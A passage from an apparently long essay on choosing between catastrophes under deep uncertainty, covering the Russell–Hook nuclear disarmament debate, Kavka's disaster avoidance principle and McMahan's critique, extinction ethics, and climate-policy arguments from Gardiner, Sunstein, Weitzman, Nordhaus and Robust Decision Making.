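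Later events fit both men's views. The Communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so one of the tyrannies they were arguing about did end, after about seventy years. But it ended while strong, free countries existed outside it, as Hook had hoped when he wrote that the West should hold out until people under Communism won their own freedom. Its collapse is weak evidence of how long a Soviet government with no rivals would have lasted, and present-day estimates of lasting tyranny also have no example of a government without rivals to draw on.

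The opponents of Communism had a similar problem with the outcome they preferred. Russell didn't claim to know whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, leave scattered bands of looters, or at best produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. He quoted an official American estimate from 1958 that a war would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Soviet citizens and everybody in Britain and western Europe. That toll would be appalling, but it would not include everyone, and Russell noted that fallout tends not to cross the equator. Hook was therefore right that it was dogmatic to predict the certain end of all life. But a war that left people alive under new dictatorships would not have saved freedom either.

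### Both red and dead

Hook's most original argument was that a policy of accepting Communist tyranny as a last resort would make it more likely. He thought that announcing the West would disarm even if Communist rule followed would leave the Soviet government with no reason to compromise, and wrote that this could "only encourage the Kremlin".

Surrender would not guarantee survival either. Hook expected China to get nuclear weapons and doubted that it would be as peaceful towards the Soviet Union as the West had been, so he thought the Western world might end up "both Red and Dead". China tested a bomb in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. Neither country used a nuclear weapon, but shared Communism had not kept them at peace.

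These points change the calculation because each option now carries a risk of both extinction and Soviet world rule. Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons means a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of Soviet rule, while disarming means a 4 percent chance of extinction and a 65 percent chance of Soviet rule. Disarming then lowers the chance of extinction by 6 percentage points and raises the chance of Soviet rule by 60. By expected value, disarming is better only if extinction is more than 10 times as bad as Soviet rule. If disarming lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 point, as it might if Hook is right, extinction would have to be more than 60 times as bad.

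The same calculation can also support Russell's position. If keeping the weapons made extinction 90 percent likely, disarming would be better even if the two disasters were equally bad. Neither man had a method for finding these numbers, and they disagreed about the probabilities as much as about values. Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons, while Russell was convinced that the arms race would almost certainly end in one.

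Hook also found it odd that his opponents often said the West was not very free, or that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin. If nuclear war is the greatest of all evils and nothing can justify risking it, those points are irrelevant, and the answer would be the same if Stalin were still alive. This is a fair objection to maximin, which ignores how bad the lesser disaster is. It doesn't apply to someone who weighs the two disasters against each other, since for that person a milder tyranny is a reason to run less risk of war.

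Hook also rejected the idea that the bomb had changed the ethics of resistance. If fear of a terrible death justified giving in to the Soviet Union, he asked, why had anyone been right to die fighting Hitler? The sociologist Dennis Wrong, writing in the same symposium, thought the language of courage made no sense for the mechanical killing of millions in a few seconds. Those who fought Hitler could also expect other people to live on in freedom, which a war of extinction would rule out. Hook acknowledged this reply but did not believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

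### The third option

Hook thought it "patently absurd" to say that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, because it was doing neither. He thought the balance of terror could continue until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. Other contributors to the symposium agreed. The critic Irving Howe conceded that the West might one day face that choice but saw no point in making it while other courses were open. The historian Arthur Schlesinger thought that unilateral disarmament was the quickest way to make the choice real. Limited cooperation was also possible. The online essay *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, after the United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952.

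The false-dilemma reply is correct but incomplete, because deterrence leaves some risk of both disasters. Wrong saw this most clearly. He wrote that humanity would have to live with some risk of nuclear destruction unless people forgot how to make the bomb or a world government gained sole control of it. The West had to decide how to balance that risk against the risk of Communist expansion, and he thought the arms race might soon reach a point where reducing one meant increasing the other. The philosopher Gregory Kavka later analyzed this trade-off formally.

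Russell objected to the third option because its risk builds up over time. American bombers had set off towards the Soviet Union after radar operators mistook flocks of birds, and once the moon, for missiles, but each time someone discovered the error and recalled them. He wrote that a fatal mistake was not very probable in any given month but became "almost a certainty" over the years of a long cold war.

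Hook said little about the danger of accidental war. He argued that Communist leaders would never start a war unless they expected an easy victory, which is a reason to discount a deliberate attack but not a war started because someone misread a radar screen.

The chance of a fatal mistake over many years depends on the monthly risk of war. If that risk is a constant *m*, the chance of at least one war in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Over the 360 months from 1961 to 1991, a monthly risk of 1 percent gives a 97 percent chance of war, while a risk of 0.1 percent gives about 30 percent.

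No nuclear war happened in those thirty years, so the third option lasted much longer than Russell expected. This is evidence against his forecast, since at a risk of 1 percent a month the world had only about a 3 percent chance of avoiding war. It is much weaker evidence that Hook was right to be confident. At 0.1 percent a month, the world would have had about a 70 percent chance of avoiding war, so thirty years of peace are hardly enough to distinguish that risk from no risk at all, even though a 30 percent chance of nuclear war is large.

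Peace is even weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would have killed everyone, because such a war would have left nobody to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same argument about particle colliders. This problem mostly disappears for a war with survivors, the kind the official estimate of 1958 described, so the long peace does count against the highest estimates of that risk.

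## Nuclear deterrence: Kavka's rule for choosing between two disasters

In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka formalized the kind of choice that had divided Russell and Hook. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice*, he asked whether a superpower should go on threatening nuclear retaliation or give up its nuclear weapons while its rival keeps them. As Kavka described it, deterrence carries a smaller risk of nuclear war, the graver disaster, while disarmament carries a greater risk of domination by the rival.

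Kavka (1987) returned to the problem in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He compared disarmament with "minimum deterrence", not with the large arsenals of the time. He thought this more limited policy was far better than what either superpower was doing. To keep the problem manageable, he ignored all other nuclear powers.

### Why the usual rules don't fit

Kavka thought that officials facing this choice could be confident that nuclear war is worse than domination, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, without knowing how much worse or how much less likely. He called this "two-dimensional uncertainty" because both the probabilities and the values lack reliable figures. It is milder than full Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't even rank the probabilities.

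A ranking is not enough to calculate expected value. If deterrence risks only war, with probability *p*, and disarmament risks only domination, with probability *q*, deterrence has the higher expected value when war is less than *q*/*p* times as bad as domination. Officials who have only the rankings know that war is worse than domination and that *q* is greater than *p*, but they don't know whether war is more or less than *q*/*p* times as bad.

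Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but Kavka didn't think it suited the problem either. It would reject deterrence however small the chance of war, unless war could also happen after disarmament. In that case both options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't decide between them.

### The disaster avoidance principle

Kavka's own rule is that when people choose between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty, it is rational to pick "the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". People following it add up the chances of every disaster an option might lead to, regardless of which disaster it would be. McMahan (1986) quotes the rule in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* while arguing for the opposite policy.

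The rule makes most sense when the disasters are equally bad. Each option's expected loss is then its total chance of disaster multiplied by the same harm, so the option with the lower chance has the lower expected loss. We can therefore compare the options without estimating the harm or the exact chances.

Kavka limited the principle to choices between potential disasters in which the chooser lacks reliable figures but is confident of the rankings. The graver disaster must also not be too likely. Kavka conceded that if deterrence made war highly probable, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and ensuring that any disaster was the lesser one would matter more.

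Other conditions follow from what the principle leaves out:

- The disasters must be of comparable badness, since the principle counts them all alike.
- The outcomes that are not disasters must differ little from one another, compared with the gap between any of them and a disaster.
- The options must differ clearly in their total chance of disaster. Otherwise a trivial difference would settle the choice.

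Without such conditions the rule would lead to absurd choices, because it would reject any benefit, however large, that raised the chance of disaster by one in a billion. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) gives a more general reason for caution about the rule. The philosopher Martin Peterson had proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other decision criteria. Stewart extends these proofs to deep uncertainty, where defenders of precaution had hoped to escape the conflict.

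In the nuclear case, war and domination are both disasters, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Kavka argued that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, which makes deterrence the option less likely to end in disaster. He concluded that deterrence is permissible from a utilitarian point of view, which judges policies by their effects on everyone's welfare.

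McMahan found a gap in this reasoning. Kavka compared war under deterrence with domination after disarmament, but either disaster could follow either policy. Suppose that deterrence carries a 10 percent chance of war and a 15 percent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of domination. War under deterrence is then less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but the total chance of disaster is 25 percent under deterrence and 21 percent after disarmament. To be sure of his conclusion from rankings alone, Kavka also has to assume that war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

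McMahan thought that assumption doubtful. He expected a large nuclear war to be very unlikely after disarmament, because such a war needs two armed sides. And the strongest supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that small American weaknesses might let the Soviet Union force a surrender. But the gap matters only when the totals are close. If domination were nearly certain after disarmament, deterrence would still be the better choice, and McMahan allowed that it might then be rational to prefer it.

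### When the graver disaster is extinction

The condition of comparable badness causes more trouble. Since *q* can't exceed 1, the ratio *q*/*p* can't exceed 1/*p*. Even if disarmament made domination certain, deterrence with a 10 percent chance of war would have the higher expected value only if war were less than 10 times as bad as domination.

Extinction could easily exceed that limit. On the earlier assumption that a world dictatorship would spoil 200 of humanity's next 10,000 years, extinction is 50 times as bad. Deterrence would then have the higher expected value only if its chance of causing extinction were below 2 percent, and that threshold would be lower if domination were less than certain.

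Nuclear war might not cause extinction. When McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely. That December, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". A companion paper by a group of biologists did not rule out human extinction. McMahan added a note saying that the findings strengthened his case. Kavka also mentions that retaliation might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the air to destroy the human race.

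Even a modest chance that war would cause extinction can make war worse than domination. If war had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity and extinction were 50 times as bad as domination, that risk alone would make war 5 times as bad as domination, before counting the harm from wars that humanity survives.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction differs in kind from mass death because it also prevents future generations from being born. It would end the common world in which people continue the work of those before them and leave something to those after them. Schell concluded that humanity has no right to gamble with such a loss, and that we should treat possible extinction as we would certain extinction.

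Schell's conclusion can guide a choice only if some policy carries no chance of extinction. Even disarmament carries some risk, because a disarmed country could rearm in a crisis and another might have hidden a few weapons. Nelson (2024) works out that if we treat a nuclear catastrophe as infinitely bad, the preference for general disarmament depends only on whether achieving and maintaining it would be safe enough. Assigning infinite badness doesn't settle that question, so the choice still depends on uncertain probabilities.

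The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He reasoned that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the surviving 1 percent could eventually rebuild it.

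On Parfit's timescale, a 200-year dictatorship would take up one five-millionth of the future. If a war had just a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the expected number of years lost would be 50,000 times the length of the dictatorship. The two disasters would then not be comparable, and Kavka's principle would not apply. A dictatorship that never ended would make them comparable again, which is why Hook's question about permanence remains important.

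Some defenders of deterrence denied that the loss of future generations makes extinction worse. They argued that people who are never born lose nothing, while people born under a dictatorship suffer from it. McMahan answered with another idea of Parfit's. Soviet rule would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a time everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off. The reason for sparing later generations a dictatorship must therefore be impersonal, and McMahan thought that, from an impersonal point of view, it mattered more that people exist than that they be free.

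Counting lost lives doesn't fully explain why extinction is so bad, though. McMahan imagines that people could settle a second planet and double the number of future people. Deciding not to go would prevent about as many lives as extinction on Earth would, but hardly anyone would think it as bad. He explains the difference much as Schell does, by arguing that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of living people's projects. Someone who gives most weight to those losses can regard extinction as far worse than domination without accepting a figure like 50,000.

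### One percent a year

Kavka's ranking also depends on the period it covers because, as Russell had warned, a small risk of war builds up over time. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

| Yearly risk of war | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

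Suppose that disarming carries a single 30 percent chance of domination and no chance of war. Deterrence with a 1 percent annual risk of disaster is much safer over the next decade, but after 36 years its accumulated risk passes 30 percent and the ranking reverses. Officials who applied Kavka's principle to one year at a time would miss this reversal, because each year they would compare 1 percent with 30 percent and decide to keep the weapons.

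They could plan to disarm later, but delay alone doesn't help, because twenty years of deterrence followed by disarmament would combine both dangers, for a total of about 43 percent. Waiting helps only if it makes a safer way out possible, such as a treaty or a less hostile rival, and over a long period that possibility is the best argument for deterrence. If twenty years of deterrence reduced the danger of domination from 30 percent to 5, the total chance of disaster would be about 22 percent, lower than the 30 percent danger of disarming at once.

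This partly happened when the Soviet Union, the rival whose domination Kavka's readers feared, broke up in 1991, but the nuclear weapons remained. Rendall (2022) argues that nobody can sustain deterrence indefinitely, however low the risk of war in the short run, and that policymakers pay too little attention to the long run. He points to the expansion of NATO and the Russian invasion of Ukraine as signs that governments have wasted the time. In an earlier article, Rendall (2007) noted that disarmament might make people now alive less safe while benefiting later generations. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens over the next few years therefore has a reason to keep postponing disarmament.

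The political scientist Joseph Nye rejects the idea that arithmetic makes nuclear war inevitable. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, he points out that the probabilities of human interactions depend on one another, unlike those of separate coin tosses. That dependence doesn't by itself remove the problem. If each year carries a 1 percent risk of war, given that none has happened before, the total risk after 50 years is still 39 percent. Dependence lowers the total if peace makes later years safer, for instance because leaders learn from their crises. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total would never rise above about 18 percent.

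### Whether anyone can rank the probabilities

Kavka's principle requires less knowledge than expected value does, but it still depends on correct rankings. McMahan disputed the rankings, arguing that the Soviet Union would find it hard to dominate even a disarmed United States. He thought nuclear threats would probably lead the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into building their own nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would then have to control a large and hostile population. He admitted that it was "a matter of speculation" how much disarmament would raise the risk of domination.

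McMahan also gave war under deterrence a higher probability than Kavka did. Both sides were building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's weapons, which gave each a reason to strike first in a crisis, and false alarms were common. If the United States disarmed, it would remove the main target for a first strike, and an accidental Soviet launch could not set off American retaliation.

McMahan therefore proposed a rival rule. A policy is better if it lowers the chance of the worse disaster without raising the chance of the lesser one by significantly more, provided its other drawbacks don't outweigh the gain. For example, a change that made war 10 percentage points less likely and domination 12 points more likely would probably pass, although it would fail Kavka's test because it slightly raises the total chance of disaster. McMahan's rule takes into account that war is worse, but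 it requires officials to compare the sizes of two changes in probability. This takes more information than a ranking, and officials may not have that information under two-dimensional uncertainty.

The long peace is only weak evidence that war under deterrence is unlikely. Weiner (2023) notes that many accounts of nuclear near misses assume that calm judgment and technical safeguards tend to prevent nuclear war. She contrasts this assumption with the scholar Benoît Pelopidas's argument that the world has been lucky.

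Engineers have methods for estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened, and Martin Hellman finds it surprising that nuclear strategists haven't seriously considered them. For a reactor, analysts can estimate how often each pump fails and work out what happens if it does. Hellman admits that deterrence is harder to analyse, because crises vary in severity and depend heavily on human behaviour, whereas a pump usually either works or doesn't. This kind of analysis might still show which steps towards war are the most dangerous, even if its final estimate were too rough to settle Kavka's ranking.

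Kavka admitted that no one really knows whether milder threats of retaliation deter as well as severe ones. He thought cautious leaders would probably be deterred by either. But a reckless leader might come to power later, and Kavka expected governments to be slow to recognize one, as the Western democracies had been with Hitler. Since a single failure could be catastrophic, he wanted a policy that would work in the widest possible range of circumstances. This reasoning is close to robust satisficing, and it favours the more severe threat only if that threat doesn't make war by accident or panic more likely.

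### Lackey, Goodin and the wrongness of the threat

Even if deterrence is the option less likely to end in disaster, it may involve an intention to kill millions of innocent people. Kavka agreed that carrying out that intention after a devastating attack would be wrong, because retaliation could no longer prevent the attack. He argued that forming the intention could still be right if it was the only reliable way to prevent an enormous injustice and was very likely to work.

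The philosopher Douglas Lackey compared this to a man who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets. The intention is plainly wrong, even though the man knows he will probably never meet one. Kavka replied that the man's intention prevents nothing. He changed the example so that the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him, and only a sincere intention to spit will keep the minority away. Kavka thought it permissible to form the intention in that case.

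Lackey also said that the worse the retaliation would be, the surer we must be that we will never have to carry it out. He thought we must be "nearly certain" in the case of nuclear weapons. Kavka answered that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the prevented attack would be, so less than near certainty might be enough. If retaliation could cause extinction, though, the attack it prevents would have to be extraordinarily bad to justify much risk, which raises the problem of comparable badness again.

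Lackey's *Immoral Risks* argues against deterrence without adding up its consequences. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed a related test, that those who threaten retaliation must be able to show the people they endanger that the policy benefits those people on the whole. Kavka thought this too strict because it could rule out quarantines, which may not benefit the people confined, and private cars, which may not benefit people who don't drive. But the harms in both examples are limited, and a society can compensate the people who suffer them. Nobody could compensate the victims of a nuclear war that killed everyone, including people in countries that took no part in the dispute.

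The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected to relying on probabilities at all. In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, an essay from the 1980s, he argued that nobody can estimate them well enough to stake so much on them. He thought deterrence could only make a nuclear war between the superpowers unlikely, but such a war would be impossible if one of them gave up its weapons.

Another critic, Anthony Kenny, held that only certainty of success could excuse a deterrent threat. Kavka replied that a sufficient likelihood could excuse it, and his reply applies here. Disarmament doesn't offer certainty either, since it could still lead to domination or rearmament. Goodin's argument is strongest if nuclear war between two armed sides is the only route to extinction, because disarmament would then rule out the graver disaster and only the lesser one would remain possible.

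## Climate change: precaution against an unknown worst case

Climate policy requires weighing a possible catastrophe against economic cost. Burning less fossil fuel can hurt people badly, especially poor people who need cheap energy, but economists can estimate that cost better than anyone can estimate the chance of tyranny. A government that finds it has spent too much can also stop. So climate change is a simpler case for precaution than nuclear disarmament, where the lesser harm, tyranny, might have been permanent.

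Scientists summarize the danger of climate change as "climate sensitivity", the eventual rise in average global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, Heal and Millner (2017) compare twenty published probability distributions for it, all from respectable research groups, and find large differences. They advise against simply averaging the distributions, because the models behind them share data and equations. Economic models of extreme warming cannot be weighted by past accuracy, because the world has so far warmed too little to show which one is best. Heal and Millner quote the economist Robert Pindyck, who says the formulas for turning warming into lost output have "no theoretical or empirical foundation". Uncertainty about climate sensitivity is therefore bounded, while uncertainty about the harm from extreme warming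 is closer to pure uncertainty.

### When to prepare for the worst

Defenders of precaution often start from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would use maximin. He considered it an unusual rule that makes sense only under special conditions:

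- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should act against a grave danger even if nobody can say how likely it is. He limited the principle to realistic threats that meet those conditions, in response to critics who had objected that any worry, however fanciful, could justify stopping any activity. He imagines a choice in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, it would be foolhardy to risk the bullet for an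 extra $50.

Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions for precaution because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic, but calling a threat unrealistic means saying it is too unlikely to matter, so he needs at least a rough idea of the odds. He also thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions, and Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Nuclear power could have replaced some of the coal that has since warmed the planet, so precaution against one unknown worst case may have made another more likely.

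*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single precautionary principle. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

### Sunstein's assessment of maximin

Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin against four objections, the mildest being that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If people could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they would pay it without needing a theory. Sunstein accepts that real choices are rarely so easy. He expects governments following maximin on climate change would have to spend a great deal immediately, and higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty. Gardiner's claim that little would be lost is therefore the weakest part of his case. It is harder to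 decide whether to follow maximin when doing so is expensive.

Economists also objected to Rawls that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Suppose that a bold option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome, while a cautious one offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the cautious option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, which people lack under Knightian uncertainty. But he admits that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty. If the chance of disaster is known to lie between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin still demands protection however much it costs. Scientists can put some limits on the probabilities of climate outcomes, so his reply is a weaker defence of maximin in climate policy than it seems.

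If Friedman is right to reject Knight's distinction, there is no uncertainty for maximin to deal with. Sunstein answers, much as Elster did, that a probability inferred from a choice needn't reflect the real odds, since an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of Sunstein's two Labrador retrievers. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, sides with Friedman because officials can't avoid choosing. He therefore calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking and wants American agencies to keep using cost-benefit analysis. But he warns them not to rely on the numbers alone when the answer depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

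*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people can reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they have exact probabilities, and that this attitude supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. Anyone who accepts that argument can avoid this dispute, because they can favour strong climate policy without proving that the odds are unknowable.

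Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. He largely agrees, because officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1 and 5 percent. His only reservation is that exceptional cases occur and that we are living with some of them.

Sunstein concludes that officials should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring gains of $2 billion a year or losses of $10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it, but a country that can easily bear the loss has little reason to give up the possible gain. Maximin is appropriate when the worst case is far worse than anything the other option could bring and avoiding it means giving up little. Officials can apply this test without probabilities, but they need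 to know roughly how much the outcomes differ, which maximin doesn't require.

Precautions that are affordable individually can be ruinous together. Suppose a country faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If protection against each catastrophe costs 5 percent of national income, protection against all twenty takes the whole income and leaves nothing for the lesser hazards. So the condition that little is lost has to apply to all the precautions together, and a government that can't afford them all needs some idea of which catastrophes are likelier.

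### The dismal theorem

Expected value can be as alarming as maximin when nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". He derived it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) by asking what people can learn about rare disasters from limited experience.

Let *C* be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Let *y* be the logarithm of *C*, so that zero means no change and a large negative number means near-total ruin. Suppose first that *y* follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation, *s*, we know. The probability of very bad outcomes then shrinks extremely fast, roughly as e^(−*y*²/2*s*²).

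In practice, we have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, such as the findings of separate climate studies. Many values of *s* are compatible with these observations, so a forecast has to average over them, giving more weight to those that fit better. Very wide spreads get little weight, but they make extreme outcomes so much more likely that they account for most of the forecast probability of those outcomes. The result is a fat-tailed distribution called Student's *t*, in which the probability of ruin shrinks only as a power of *y*. The chance of an outcome at least five spreads below the mean is about one in 3.5 million if we know the spread, but about one in 3,700 if we have to estimate it from ten observations.

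Losses also hurt more as people get poorer. Weitzman set a common measure of risk aversion at 2, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth 1/*C*². At 1 percent of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. In terms of *y*, this value is e^(−2*y*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls.

We find the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption by multiplying its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. In the far tail, the value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power, so their product grows without limit. The sum is therefore infinite, and so is the expected loss from climate change. More observations move the point where this growth begins further into the tail, but no finite number of observations removes it.

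Weitzman concluded that the theory may not need a separate assumption of ambiguity aversion, because ordinary expected value already gives great weight to an unknown spread. A strict Knightian could object that Weitzman gets this result by assigning probabilities to the possible spreads, including those far beyond anyone's experience.

Weitzman didn't suggest that society should spend everything it has on the climate. He removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. For individuals, he put this "value of a statistical life" at roughly 100 times yearly consumption, so a person would give up about 1 percent of consumption to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. He thought the figure for civilization should be much higher and used 1,000 as an example. With that figure, society should pay about 83 percent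 of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a figure of 100, the same formula gives about 33 percent, so the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows.

To show that climate change might have such a tail, Weitzman combined 22 studies and estimated a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Thawing soils could also release more carbon, so he assumed that a doubling of greenhouse gases would bring a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They now look too high. In 2021 the United Nations climate panel concluded that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5°C, although that measure leaves out the slow carbon releases that worried him.

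### Nordhaus's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus had built the best-known model supporting gradual emissions cuts. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he granted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out those conditions more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

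One condition is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the odds of impact are one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

The other condition is a very fat tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption *c* near zero is proportional to *c*^*k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail, and α measures risk aversion. The expected loss is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than α, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. For example, the loss is finite if *k* is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite if *k* is 1 and α is 3.5. Weitzman's result is more extreme partly because he assumed a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption, which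 makes near-total ruin much more likely.

To see how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods and by more than half in about 1 percent. Despite these declines, he estimated that the tail was thin enough that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure.

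This evidence has the same weakness as Russell's list of fallen tyrannies. When war or a collapse in commodity prices ruined one country, others could still send aid and buy its exports. A worldwide climate catastrophe might leave nobody able to help, and the data contain no such case.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity can't be above about 12°C. The records show temperature and carbon dioxide rising together, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so attributing all the warming to the gas should overstate its effect. The resulting estimate is therefore an upper limit, like the one the Los Alamos physicists used for nitrogen. But it is a limit on warming rather than harm, and 12°C of warming could still be catastrophic.

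His most useful point for other choices is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. Weitzman asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). If the expected loss is infinite under two policies, expected value can't rank them. That would be a serious problem for using the theorem where the remedy for extinction risk might be permanent tyranny.

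Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun". Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already responded to the first version of these criticisms. He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, for instance by cutting off the tail, but argued that the result then depends on where the analyst cuts it and on the formula for damage. Nordhaus's model used a formula based on the square of the temperature rise, which economists had adopted mainly because it was familiar. Weitzman compared it with an exponential formula that fits mild warming equally well, and no observation can show which is right. If both formulas put the loss at 3 percent of consumption for 3°C of warming, Nordhaus's gives 26 percent for 10°C and 58 percent for 20°C, while the exponential one gives 29 and 74 percent.

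Nordhaus thought governments could learn how bad the danger was and change course in time. Weitzman doubted this because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. About 35 percent of any amount added remains after 100 years, and about 20 percent after 1,000. Waiting to learn more therefore does harm that it didn't do for Compton's physicists.

As Nordhaus argues, the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman is right that an exact figure for the best policy, calculated mainly from mild outcomes, implies more certainty than anyone has.

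### Plans that work in many futures

Analysts can also look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever figures turn out to be right. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this around 2000, called Robust Decision Making. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) illustrates it with an early study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert.

Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of an economy in which many different people decide how to use energy. When the evidence didn't settle a quantity's value, they gave it a plausible range. There were far too many combinations to run them all, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent the rest. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and varied them. In each simulated future, they measured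 each policy's "regret", which is how far it fell short of the best policy for that future.

Analysts next look for conditions that would make a plan fail. In this study, the combination could beat the tax alone if people had varied preferences and if either the new technology got much cheaper with large-scale use or people learned about it as they adopted it. Finally, the analysts search the combinations they left out for counterexamples, revise the plan if they find any, and run the simulations again. Officials get a list of the assumptions their plan depends on instead of a single forecast.

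Analysts who use this method usually choose by robust satisficing, which favours the option with acceptable results across the widest range of plausible futures. Suppose an ambitious plan is the best in 60 of 100 simulated futures but disastrous in the other 40, while a modest plan is never the best but is acceptable in 95. Robust satisficing favours the modest plan. Unlike maximin, it doesn't rank plans solely by their worst possible future.

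Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule relies on the probabilities it was supposed to do without. An analyst who says that a plan works in more futures has to decide how much each future counts. If they all count equally, the rule gives the same answer as assuming all futures are equally likely and choosing the plan with the best chance of an acceptable result. The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Simulating ten variations of a very hot future instead of one makes strict climate policies look more robust, although nothing about the climate has changed.

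The two philosophers suggest a possible answer for a version of the rule that counts probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact distribution, no single distribution is the true one, and the share of distributions in which a plan succeeds isn't the probability that it will succeed. They aren't sure this is convincing, and they think it fails for the ordinary version, which counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

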